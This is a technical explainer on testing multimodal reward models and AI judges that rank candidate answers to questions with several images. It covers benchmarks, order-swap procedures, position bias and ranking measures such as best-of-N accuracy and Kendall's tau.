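# Ranking candidate responses to questions about several images with multimodal reward models

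## What a multimodal reward model does, and what ranking means here

A multimodal reward model scores or compares responses to a prompt that contains images as well as text. Developers usually make one by further training a pretrained vision-language model (the backbone), which takes images and text as input and writes text. They use the reward model's scores or verdicts to pick the best of several answers (the candidates) from another model, or to train that other model.

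We only partly know whether such a model can rank candidates when the question comes with several images. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark*, called current multimodal reward models "nearly incapable" of multi-image ranking, but they tested choices between two candidates. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tested whether models could pick the best of four candidates, but each prompt had one image or one video. A small 2024 test combined several images with more than two candidates, using general-purpose models of that time as judges. The claim that reward models cannot rank answers to multi-image questions is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many candidates and images were tested.

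### How images reach the model

A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a vector (a list of numbers). A vision-language model also turns pictures into vectors. Its vision encoder cuts a picture into small patches and computes vectors from them, and a separate small network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The language model then receives a single sequence of image and text tokens. Three photographs become three blocks of image tokens in that sequence, and the model has to keep track of which block is which. This can go wrong even when the model is only answering a question, with no candidates to judge. Cheng and colleagues examined 282 responses from OpenAI's o1 and found that a small number failed because the model mistook the order of the images.

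The number of tokens per image varies a lot between reward models. Cheng and colleagues list 256 for IXC-2.5-Reward, 729 for LLaVA-Critic, and 4 to 16,384 for R1-Reward. The questions in their benchmark have 6.17 images on average, which at 729 tokens each comes to about 4,500 tokens, not counting the question text and the candidate responses.

For models that accept only one image at a time, *Mementos* (2024), a benchmark of image sequences, joined all the frames of a sequence into one composite picture. A model that uses a fixed 256 tokens per image then has to represent four frames, for example, with those 256 tokens. Models also receive video as images, in the form of sampled frames. When Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on video, they gave it 16 frames as if they were 16 separate images. A video question therefore most closely resembles a multi-image question, which is a prompt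 that needs information from two or more images. However, video frames mostly show one scene in order, while separate photographs may have nothing in common except the question.

### Preference pairs and what the scores are for

Suppose a user uploads three photographs of the same kitchen shelf, taken on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and asks which object disappeared during the week. Candidate A answers that it was the blue mug, which is there on Monday and Wednesday but missing on Friday. Candidate B answers that it was the radio. An annotator sees the radio in all three photographs and marks A as preferred and B as rejected. The two labeled candidates form a preference pair. Reward models are usually trained on human comparisons like this one, as *BaseReward* (2025) explains, and training pushes the score of the preferred candidate above that of the rejected one.

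"Preferred" means different things in different datasets. Cheng and colleagues used reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written and human annotators had corrected, with the corrected version as the accepted candidate and the faulty original as the rejected one. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators which of two outputs they preferred for image generation and editing tasks. For reasoning tasks, they asked whether each response reasoned correctly and formed the pairs afterwards. A reward model can learn taste from preference labels and error-finding from correctness labels, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

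Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, surveys the ways in which developers use reward signals. Three of them matter here:

- **Selecting an answer.** A model writes N candidates for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, and it leaves the answering model unchanged.
- **Labelling pairs.** A reward model or judge takes the annotator's place and decides which of two candidates is better. The labelled pairs can then train the answering model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training.
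- **Scoring samples in reinforcement learning.** In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each. Training makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely.

These uses require different abilities. Selection depends only on which candidate comes first, so a reward model can confuse second and third place without changing the result. Labelling depends on the order of two candidates. GRPO uses every score. If four answers receive 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, and training discourages the last answer as strongly as it encourages the first. An error at the bottom of the ranking therefore harms GRPO training but does not affect best-of-N selection.

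### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model, such as Skywork-VL-Reward or IXC-2.5-Reward, outputs one number per response. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) introduced the latter and describes it as a 7-billion-parameter model that can also process video. Both models attach a small scoring component, the reward head, to a vision-language backbone. In the kitchen shelf example, the input to either model is the three photographs, the question and candidate A, formatted as a conversation in which the user asks and the assistant replies. The model might output 2.1. If a second run with candidate B instead gives 0.4, A ranks higher. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between two such scores, so a score of 2.1 on its own does not show that the answer is good. Because each run contains a single candidate, the order in which a tester lists the candidates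 cannot affect the result, but the model also cannot detect that A and B contradict each other about the radio.

A generative judge writes out its verdict. LLaVA-Critic receives one input containing the three photographs, the question, both candidates and instructions on what to look for. It then writes that the first response is better, with a reason if the prompt requests one. R1-Reward takes the same material but first writes an analysis, which might go through the shelf day by day, and then gives its verdict in a separately marked block. General vision-language models can also act as judges, with a suitable prompt and no special training. A generative judge can compare the candidates directly and explain its verdict. However, the verdict may depend on which candidate comes first, so a tester has to run each pair again in reverse order (an order swap) before trusting it.

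Some models have features of both kinds. MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique of each response and then scores it. Yang and colleagues' model outputs numbers, as a scalar reward model does, but receives all candidates in one input, so it can take earlier candidates into account when scoring later ones. This is joint scoring, as opposed to separate scoring, where the model runs once for each candidate.

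With more than two candidates, the choice of method starts to affect how much computation ranking takes. Scoring four candidates separately takes four runs, or eight with MM-RLHF-Reward. A judge that compares pairs needs six comparisons, or twelve with an order swap, and the tester then ranks the candidates by how many comparisons each one wins (win-count ranking). Eight candidates need 28 comparisons without the swap, and the judge has to process the photographs again in every one. Direct selection and joint scoring avoid this repetition because each takes a single run. In direct selection, the tester shows the judge all the candidates at once and asks for the best.

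### Number of candidates and number of images

Researchers use the word "ranking" for several different tasks. Cheng and colleagues report "ranking accuracy" for a choice between two candidates. This is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred candidate higher, and random guessing would score 50%. Yang and colleagues mainly use best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model puts the best candidate first. With four candidates, random guessing would score 25%. Neither measure requires the model to get the complete order right, which a random guess would do once in 24 attempts with four candidates. *RealBench* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, uses "multi-image ranking" for an unrelated task that involves no candidate answers, putting shuffled images in the order that a text describes.

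Adding images and adding candidates make the task harder in different ways. With more images, there are more places where the evidence may lie. To reject candidate B, for example, a model must find the radio in Friday's photograph and not confuse that photograph with Wednesday's. With more candidates, the evidence stays the same, but the model has more claims to check against it, and its judgements must be consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has not produced a ranking. A reward model could handle either difficulty and still fail at the other, so a poor result with two candidates and six images does not imply a poor result with four candidates and one image, or vice versa.

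Candidates may themselves contain images, so the judge may see more images than the prompt contains. *Omni-Reward* (2025) names MJ-Bench and GenAI-Bench as reward benchmarks for image generation, which compare pictures that different systems produced. In the image-editing part of the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, a prompt has one to three input images and each candidate is an edited picture, so a judge comparing two candidates for a three-image prompt sees five images. In the text-to-image part, the prompt has no images, but the judge still sees two. Doing well on this part requires comparing two pictures with a text, which is a different skill from combining information across the photographs in a question.

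The table classifies the main benchmarks along these dimensions. Cheng and colleagues' MMRB is unrelated to Multimodal RewardBench 2, whose paper abbreviates its name to MMRB2.

| Benchmark | Candidates per comparison | Visual material in the prompt | Images in the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 2 | Image | No |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 2 | Image | No |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 2 | Image | No |
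| VideoRewardBench | 2 | Video | No |
| MMRB, reward subset | 2 | Several images | No |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 2 | From none to several images, depending on the task | Yes, in most tasks |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4, from a ranking of 8 | One image | No |
| MR²Bench-Video | 4, from up to 19 models | One video | No |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, image-sequence part | 2, or a batch from 4 models | More than four images | No |

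Yang and colleagues describe the first three benchmarks in the table as pairwise image comparisons, but a few of the prompts may still hold more than one image. Multimodal RewardBench certainly has two candidates per prompt, because Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, describe 5,211 triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. MM-RLHF RewardBench may require a model to get more than single pairs right, since *Learning What Matters* (2026) mentions "strict ranking criteria" for it. The single image listed for MR²Bench-Image is an inference from Yang and colleagues' term for its items, "prompt-image pair".

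Scores from different rows are not on the same scale. A score of 55% is barely above chance (50%) on a pairwise benchmark but more than double chance (25%) on a best-of-four one, and the six-benchmark average that Yang and colleagues report mixes the two kinds of benchmark. Results on a single benchmark can also depend on the measure used. VL-RewardBench has an overall accuracy, which counts every decision equally, and a macro accuracy, which averages over the task categories so that a large category does not dominate. In *Learning What Matters*, Skywork-VL-Reward beats IXC-2.5-Reward by almost seven points on overall accuracy (72.98% against 66.16%) but by only 0.27 points on macro accuracy. Most of its lead in overall accuracy comes from the hallucination category, where it scores 79.84% against 65.29%.

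### The one test with several images and several candidates

Only the last benchmark in the table combines several images with more than two candidates. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took image sequences from Mementos, which show daily life, comics and robots, and collected answers from four models. For 100 of these items, the judge ranked the answers by quality. The researchers then measured the edit distance between its ranking and the human one, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement. GPT-4V did best with 0.411, followed by Qwen-VL-Plus (0.5), the video model Chat-UniVi (0.556) and Qwen-VL-Max (0.63). Random rankings of four answers would average about 0.66 if the distance is divided by four, so Qwen-VL-Max was close to chance.

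GPT-4V's other results suggest that the number of candidates was the greater difficulty. With ties left out, it agreed with humans on 83.6% of the image-sequence pairs, above its 77.3% average on the study's 14 main datasets. But its batch rankings were worse on sequences than on those datasets, at 0.411 against 0.361. This is weak evidence, because the sequences differ from the other material in subject and in the models that wrote the answers, and 100 items leave a wide margin of error. All four judges were general models from early 2024 rather than purpose-trained reward models, so the test cannot show how Skywork-VL-Reward or R1-Reward would rank four answers about the kitchen shelf.

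## Testing the choice between two candidates when several images are involved

The simplest way to test a reward model on multi-image questions is to give it two candidate responses at a time. The tester builds preference pairs, keeps the prompt fixed and runs every pair in both orders. The tester should report both order-averaged accuracy, the mean of the model's accuracy in the two orders, and consistency, the share of pairs on which the model picks the same candidate both times.

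In June 2025, Cheng and colleagues followed most of this procedure with the 2,313 pairs in MMRB's reward subset, and they based their "nearly incapable" claim on the results. They published accuracies for both orders but no consistency figures. Combining the two accuracies shows that the eight models they tested failed in quite different ways.

### Building the pairs

MMRB as a whole has 4,750 questions. To build it, Cheng and colleagues collected 242 tasks from 22 existing datasets and kept those that require reasoning as well as perception. They left out hard mathematics, which other benchmarks cover. The 92 remaining tasks include choosing the next panel of a comic and finding the photograph that completes a recipe.

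GPT-4o received the images, the question and the correct answer, and wrote three step-by-step solutions. Seventeen annotators checked the steps against the images and corrected at least one step in 1,198 questions, about a quarter of the total. The reward subset pairs the corrected steps with GPT-4o's rejected originals.

In the kitchen shelf example, both candidates would conclude that the blue mug disappeared, but the rejected one would include a false step, that the mug was already missing on Wednesday. Both candidates usually reach the same answer because GPT-4o had that answer in advance. Their wording is also the same except where an annotator intervened, so a judge gains little by favouring the longer or more fluent text. But the test is narrow, because the judge has to find one faulty step in otherwise identical text, while a developer who uses a reward model to select answers mostly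 needs it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The labels have weaknesses too. The seventeen annotators spent about 200 hours on the whole benchmark. If that is their combined total, they had two and a half minutes per question to check around six images and several solutions. Some preferred candidates probably still contain errors. Random labelling errors pull a judge's accuracy towards 50%, which makes a good judge look worse, but they cannot push it below 50%.

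Pairs can also come from people's comparisons of generated pictures. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a method for building reward-model training data, starts with two pictures that an image generator made from the same text, one of which people preferred. Both pictures go into the prompt, and the candidates are verdicts such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". The method shuffles the pictures because otherwise the correct verdict would always name the same position. A tester who builds pairs this way needs to control both the order of the pictures in the prompt and the order of the candidates.

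The number of pairs determines how small a difference the test can detect. For a judge that guesses, the standard error of accuracy is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or about 1.0 point for 2,313 pairs and 3.7 points for 178. The true error is somewhat larger when each question supplies several pairs, as in MMRB, because those pairs are not independent.

### Fixing the prompt

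Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 the same instructions. They told each model to compare two responses on how accurately they describe objects, relationships and attributes, and on how useful they are, and then to choose the better one without calling a tie. LLaVA-Critic received a longer version of these criteria. R1-Reward's prompt listed no criteria and asked for a side-by-side analysis followed by "1" or "2".

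The criteria do not fit the pairs very well. Three of the four concern description, but an annotator may have corrected a faulty inference from an accurate description. LLaVA-Critic was also prompted to check the objects in each response against those in the reference answer, but most MMRB tasks are multiple-choice, and a short option often names few objects or none.

All these prompts include the reference answer. When both candidates reach the same conclusion, the reference answer doesn't reveal which one is preferred, but the judge no longer has to solve the question itself. When only one candidate's conclusion matches the reference answer, the judge can choose by comparing them. A developer selecting among new answers to users' questions has no reference answer, so the tester should leave it out unless the reward model will also receive one in use, as it might when scoring training questions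 with known answers.

Three further settings can change the result without anyone noticing:

- **Ties.** *Omni-Reward* defines two versions of its test, one without ties and one in which "equally good" is a possible label. A judge that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time, so the two versions have different chance levels. A scalar reward model can also produce a tie, by giving both candidates exactly the same score, and the tester has to decide in advance how to count it.
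- **Unreadable verdicts.** GPT-4o's accuracy of 45.51% on the first MMRB test set does not correspond to any whole number of pairs out of 2,313, since 1,052 correct verdicts would be 45.48% and 1,053 would be 45.53%. Some verdicts were probably missing or unreadable. The tester should report how many there were and whether they counted as errors.
- **Image resolution.** When an open-source model ran out of memory, Cheng and colleagues reduced the images to minimum quality and ran the question again. This is most likely to happen with questions that have many images, so a drop in accuracy on those questions could come from blurred pictures. A fixed resolution for all questions avoids the problem.

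Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only a little. When Hu and colleagues tried up to nine repetitions on their own benchmark, GPT and Gemini models gained about one percentage point and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. The extra computation is more useful for the order swap.

### Running both orders

In the first run, the judge sees the candidate about the mug as Response 1 and the one about the radio as Response 2. The second run reverses the order. The tester then converts each verdict from a position to a candidate, so "Response 1" refers to the mug candidate in the first run and the radio candidate in the second. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses this procedure for every judge that compares pairs and reports the mean accuracy over the two orders. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) does the same with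 pictures as candidates, where the judge must choose "the first image" or "the second image".

Let a be the judge's accuracy when the preferred candidate comes first, and b its accuracy when the preferred candidate comes second, both as fractions of 1. Every pair then belongs to one of four groups: right in both orders, wrong in both, right only when the preferred candidate comes first, or right only when it comes second. Several useful quantities follow from a and b alone:

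- Order-averaged accuracy is (a + b) / 2.
- The judge chooses the first response in a share (a + 1 − b) / 2 of its verdicts.
- The share of pairs right in both orders, minus the share wrong in both, equals a + b − 1.
- The share right in both orders therefore lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.
- The judge changes its choice on at least a share |a − b| of the pairs.

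Judges that behave very differently can all average 50%. A judge that always chooses the first response has a = 1 and b = 0, and is never right in both orders. One that chooses at random is right in both orders on about 25% of pairs. One that makes the same choice regardless of order, but picks the wrong candidate half the time, is right in both orders on 50%. The tester can distinguish these cases with certainty only from the individual verdicts, and so should save them and report the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders alongside the average.

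Hu and colleagues count the two verdicts on each pair as separate data points and describe this as an increase in sample size. This doesn't change the average, but the two verdicts are related, so the margin of error should still depend on the number of pairs.

### How eight models did on MMRB

The first two columns of figures are the accuracies that Cheng and colleagues published, and the rest are calculated with the formulas above. All figures are percentages.

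| Model | Test Set 1 | Test Set 2 | Order-averaged accuracy | Verdicts for the first response | Pairs right in both orders | Pairs with a changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.51 | 19.34 | 32.4 | 63 | 0 to 19.3 | at least 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.69 | 10.20 | 47.9 | 88 | 0 to 10.2 | at least 75 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 47.29 | 46.56 | 46.9 | 50 | 0 to 46.6 | at least 1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 54.02 | 30.01 | 42.0 | 62 | 0 to 30.0 | at least 24 |
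| VisualPRM-8B | 32.43 | 46.70 | 39.6 | 43 | 0 to 32.4 | at least 14 |
| R1-Reward-8B | 29.58 | 80.20 | 54.9 | 25 | 9.8 to 29.6 | at least 51 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward-7B | 38.00 | 38.00 | 38.0 | does not apply | 38.0 | 0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward-7B | 39.04 | 39.04 | 39.0 | does not apply | 39.0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the first response about 88% of the time and was right in both orders on at most one pair in ten, so its score of 85.69% on Test Set 1, by far the highest, is misleading on its own. R1-Reward favored the second response, choosing it about 75% of the time. Its average of 54.9% is still the only one above chance, and sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the standard error is at most about one point even if each question counts only once. So R1-Reward did extract some information from the pairs, but on more than half of them, swapping the order changed which response it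 chose.

Gemini-2.0 scored almost the same on both sets, and Cheng and colleagues call it the only model that seems stable. The similar scores show that it had no overall preference for either position, but its individual verdicts could still have been unstable, because a judge that chose at random would also score about the same on both sets.

GPT-4o has a different problem. Its accuracies in the two orders add up to only 64.85%, so the pairs it got wrong in both orders outnumber those it got right in both by 35 percentage points. It therefore failed to choose the corrected text in either order on at least 35% of the pairs. A preference for one position cannot explain this, because it would produce one right and one wrong verdict per pair. GPT-4o had written the rejected steps itself, which may have contributed.

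"Nearly incapable" fairly describes how useful these verdicts would be to a developer, but it describes the models themselves less accurately. A judge with no ability would average about 50%, and several of these models score clearly lower. If Skywork-VL-Reward really ranks the wrong candidate higher on 62% of pairs, it does distinguish between them, and a tester could do better than chance by reversing its choices.

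### Which candidate came first

The column for the first response is based on the assumption that the corrected text came first throughout Test Set 1 and second throughout Test Set 2. Cheng and colleagues describe the accepted and rejected samples in both sets as "randomly ordered", but when discussing the results they attribute the changes to reversing the order. The prompts they print for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and LLaVA-Critic also insert the corrected steps as Response 1 and the raw steps as Response 2.

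The results rule out random ordering within each set. If the order were random, a judge that always chose the first response would score close to 50% on both sets, and a gap of more than about four points between them would be unusual. GPT-4o-mini has a gap of 75 points, so nearly all of its pairs must have had the corrected text in the same position within each set.

The assumption is less secure for two of the models. R1-Reward's printed prompt uses the neutral labels "path1" and "path2", and VisualPRM, a model built to judge individual reasoning steps, has no printed prompt. If the sets were the other way round for R1-Reward, it would favour the first response, rather than the second, 75% of the time. The order-averaged accuracy, the range for pairs judged correctly in both orders and the minimum number of changed choices would stay the same, because they require only that every pair appear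 once in each order.

### Why two scalar reward models scored below 50%

Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward, whose scores do not depend on order, reached 38.00% and 39.04%, which is 11.5 and 10.5 standard errors below chance. Even if only the 1,198 corrected questions count as independent, both results are still about eight standard errors below chance, so bad luck is not a credible explanation.

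The most direct explanation is that both models systematically give higher scores to the uncorrected text, but the way the subset was built allows another. It has 2,313 pairs for 1,198 corrected questions, or 1.93 pairs per question, which is also the average number of distinct solutions per question in MMRB. The subset may therefore include every solution to a corrected question, even those the annotators left unchanged. The two candidates in such a pair would be identical and would normally receive the same score. If the evaluation counted equal scores as errors and 24% of the pairs were identical, a model with chance accuracy on the other pairs would score 38% overall.

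The effect could be even larger. Cheng and colleagues give 1,198 as the number of corrected questions in their text, but as the number of corrected reasoning paths in their summary of the dataset. If it counts paths, 1,115 of the 2,313 pairs contain no correction. Skywork-VL-Reward's 879 correct choices would then all come from the other 1,198 pairs, making its accuracy there 73%. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but this interpretation is less likely because the text is more explicit than the summary.

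Identical candidates cannot explain why the judges that had to choose averaged below 50%. When both texts are the same, a judge that picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50%. LLaVA-Critic's 42.0% and GPT-4o's 32.4% therefore suggest a real preference for the uncorrected text, provided that missing verdicts did not count as errors. Identical candidates might still explain the low averages of the two scalar reward models. Anyone with the pairs could settle this by removing the identical ones and counting equal scores as half right.

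### Comparisons that MMRB does not allow

The reward subset contains no single-image questions, so it can't show whether having several images makes judging harder. Testing that would require the same kind of pairs, GPT-4o's original steps against corrected ones, for questions about one image. If Skywork-VL-Reward also scored 38% on those, the number of images would not be the problem. Cheng and colleagues report only one accuracy per model and test set, so their results can't be used to compare two-image with ten-image questions either.

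Their results give little support to their suggestion that the models did badly partly because most of them had no multi-image training. According to their list of models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0 had such training and the five purpose-trained reward models did not. Mean order-averaged accuracy was 42.4% for the first group and 42.7% for the second.

The subset also has only two candidates per question, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick the best of several. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The benchmark's project page, *Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), repeats the "nearly incapable" claim, but its leaderboard only covers how well models answer the questions, not how well they judge answers.

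### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues tested newer judges on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark has 1,000 preference pairs each for text-to-image generation, image editing, interleaved generation and multimodal reasoning. In interleaved generation, each candidate is a sequence of text and pictures, such as an illustrated guide or story. In multimodal reasoning, each candidate is a solution to a visual problem, in text alone or with sketches and cropped images.

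For the first three tasks, the researchers first removed easy pairs. Nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded a pair if at least 90% of these 18 judgments agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the remaining candidates on a seven-point scale without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers removed pairs whose highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, pairs whose average rating was too close to the middle, and pairs with a tied majority vote. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained, and on these the annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time, excluding ties.

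This agreement is partly due to the selection, since the researchers had discarded the pairs that divided people. The labels are therefore reliable, but the scores are weak evidence of how judges handle the doubtful cases that are common in practice. Removing the easy pairs also lowers every judge's accuracy, perhaps unevenly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine models used in the filter, but Gemini 3 Pro was not. The nine presumably judged most of the pairs they agreed on correctly, so the filter removed many of their successes and kept the pairs they found difficult. This would lower their accuracy more than that of a judge with different weaknesses.

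In the reasoning task, a preferred candidate has the correct answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. In 676 of the pairs, the rejected candidate has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the correct answer but all three annotators found a major error in its reasoning, so these pairs are the closest match to MMRB's.

Every judge evaluated each pair in both orders, so the figures below are accuracies in percent, averaged over the two orders. The last column covers only the 178 editing pairs with two or three input images.

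| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Multi-image editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
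| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 51.4 |

The best judges are well above chance on all four tasks but short of the more than 90% that Hu and colleagues report for humans. Gemini 3 Pro has its largest lead in reasoning, where the nine-model filter was not used. GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their judge, is barely above chance there. It reached 55.8% on the 112 text-only pairs with faulty reasoning but a correct answer, far better than its 32.4% on MMRB, although the questions and candidates also differ.

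Results also depend on whether both candidates come from the same system. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different systems but only 70.4% of pairs from the same system. Two outputs of one system tend to be closer in quality. A developer who wants to select among several answers from a single model should therefore test on same-model pairs, because other pairs will probably make the accuracy look too high.

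Judges can also be biased toward candidates that contain images. On pairs where one reasoning candidate contained images and the other only text, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when annotators preferred the candidate with images, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only one. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. As with an order swap, the remedy is to include both kinds of pair in equal numbers, and to report accuracy on each kind separately. The text-only candidate is better in 153 of the benchmark's mixed pairs and the one with images in 144, so the bias's opposite effects on the two kinds largely cancel in the overall score, which would hide it.

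Hu and colleagues also tested whether these accuracies predict how well a judge selects among several candidates. For each of four other benchmarks, two models produced eight candidates per question, and seven judges each selected one through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. Judges with higher accuracy tended to select better candidates. The correlation was above 0.8 on all four benchmarks, though its exact strength is uncertain with only seven judges. When GPT-5 selected among GPT-4o's answers on EMMA, a benchmark of multimodal reasoning, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%.

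### Newer judges with several images in the prompt

In the 178 multi-image editing pairs, the task is to combine material from the input images, for example by placing objects from two photographs in a new scene. Of the prompts, 79 have two input images and 99 have three. Software agents wrote the instructions and generated some of the input images. A judge has to check whether each edited image follows the instruction and preserves the important elements of every input.

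The judges' accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% on the multi-image pairs, and most did worse on these than on editing as a whole. GPT-5 reached 71.1%, against 74.3% on single-image edits, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 53.7%, against 57.8%. These differences are within the margin of error for 178 pairs, and they depend on which single-image edits are used for comparison. On pairs from Emu-Edit, an older single-image editing dataset, GPT-4o scored 60.6%, four points below its multi-image result, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.8%, seven points above its own. The instructions differ too much between these sets for these comparisons to isolate the effect of extra images.

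The reasoning task contains a closer parallel to MMRB in the 137 pairs that use questions from *MUIRBENCH*. *MUIRBENCH* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 2,600 multiple-choice questions with 11,264 images, or about 4.3 images per question. Hu and colleagues report results on these 137 pairs for six open judges. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 76.1%, Qwen3-VL-32B 71.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B 64.2%, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 57.7% and Llama 4 Scout 35.8%. The standard error is about four points, so the three Qwen3-VL results are clearly above chance. At least some newer judges can therefore choose between two answers to a multi-image question.

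The same six judges did worse on the 355 pairs from BLINK, scoring between 43.5% and 54.6%, although Cheng and colleagues also describe BLINK as a collection of multi-image tasks. The mix of pairs may explain part of the difference, because a judge that can solve the question itself can choose more easily when the rejected candidate gives a wrong answer.

None of these six judges was trained specifically as a reward model. Hu and colleagues also tested several models that were, including UnifiedReward, which scored 55.1% on reasoning pairs with text-only candidates, against 53.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But they tested UnifiedReward and the editing model EditReward only on single-image material, because both had been trained on single-image examples. The five purpose-trained reward models in the MMRB test remain the more direct evidence of how such models perform on multi-image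 questions.

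## Testing the ranking of three or more candidates

A judge that chooses well between two candidates may still fail to find the best of four, so a developer who wants best-of-N selection has to test that ability separately. The main multimodal test is MR²Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026. Most judges they tested did about equally well whether they compared the four candidates in pairs or all at once. R1-Reward was the clearest exception, as its accuracy on images fell from 58.8% with pairs to 40.0% with all four together. MR²Bench has no prompts with several separate photographs, so its results apply to multi-image questions only indirectly.

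### Three measures of a ranking

Suppose the question about the kitchen shelf now has four candidates. A names the blue mug as the missing object and B names the radio. C names both the radio and the clock, which are in all three photographs. D claims that the photographs show three different shelves. An annotator ranks them A, B, C, D. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, and another ranks them A, D, C, B.

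| Measure | B, A, C, D | A, D, C, B | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 accuracy | Wrong | Right | 25% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 50% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Without ties, it equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so reporting both is useful only for checking the figures.

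The second model is better for best-of-N selection, but it would be a bad choice for GRPO because it ranks the worst candidate second. A tester should therefore choose the main measure based on how the developer will use the scores.

Best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a prompt counts as a failure if even one candidate ranks above the best one, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes for text reward models. If a judge is right on 77% of pairs and its errors are independent, it places the best of four first on only 46% of prompts (0.77 cubed). A judge that scores near 50% on best-of-four can therefore still be fairly good at pairwise comparison. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a text benchmark, also uses four candidates and a 25% chance level. It scores prompts with several correct answers separately, checking that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, because choosing a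 single best answer would be arbitrary.

Ranking all the candidates correctly is harder still. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second measure on MM-RLHF RewardBench, Acc+, which counts a sample only if the model ranks all its pairs correctly. GPT-4o ranked 58.2% of pairs correctly, but got every pair right in only 26.0% of samples. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long written reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best of four reports in 81% of cases and ranked all four correctly in 31%. Qwen3-235B was about as good at picking the best report (79%), but ranked all four correctly in 61% of cases. These percentages correspond to only about 33 sets of four reports.

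### Win counts and cycles

To rank four candidates by win counts, a generative judge makes six comparisons, or twelve with an order swap. The verdicts do not always fit together. Suppose the judge prefers A to B because it finds the radio in Friday's photograph, and B to C because C contains two errors. When it compares C with A, it mistakes Wednesday's photograph for Friday's, sees the mug there and prefers C. All three beat D. The result is a cycle:

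- A beats B and D: 2 wins.
- B beats C and D: 2 wins.
- C beats A and D: 2 wins.
- D beats nothing: 0 wins.

Three candidates now share first place, so the tester needs a rule to break the tie. A program that takes the first candidate with the highest count would choose A. If the file lists candidates from best to worst, this rule marks the judge correct even though it didn't single out the best candidate. The tester can avoid this by breaking ties at random, or by giving a third of a point when the best candidate is one of three tied for first.

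Cycles are common among weak judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave text judges answers from three models at a time and averaged the verdicts over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models had answered. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% rate of cycles expected from a judge that decided each comparison by coin toss. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were of similar strength, which is also usually the case when a developer samples several answers from one model.

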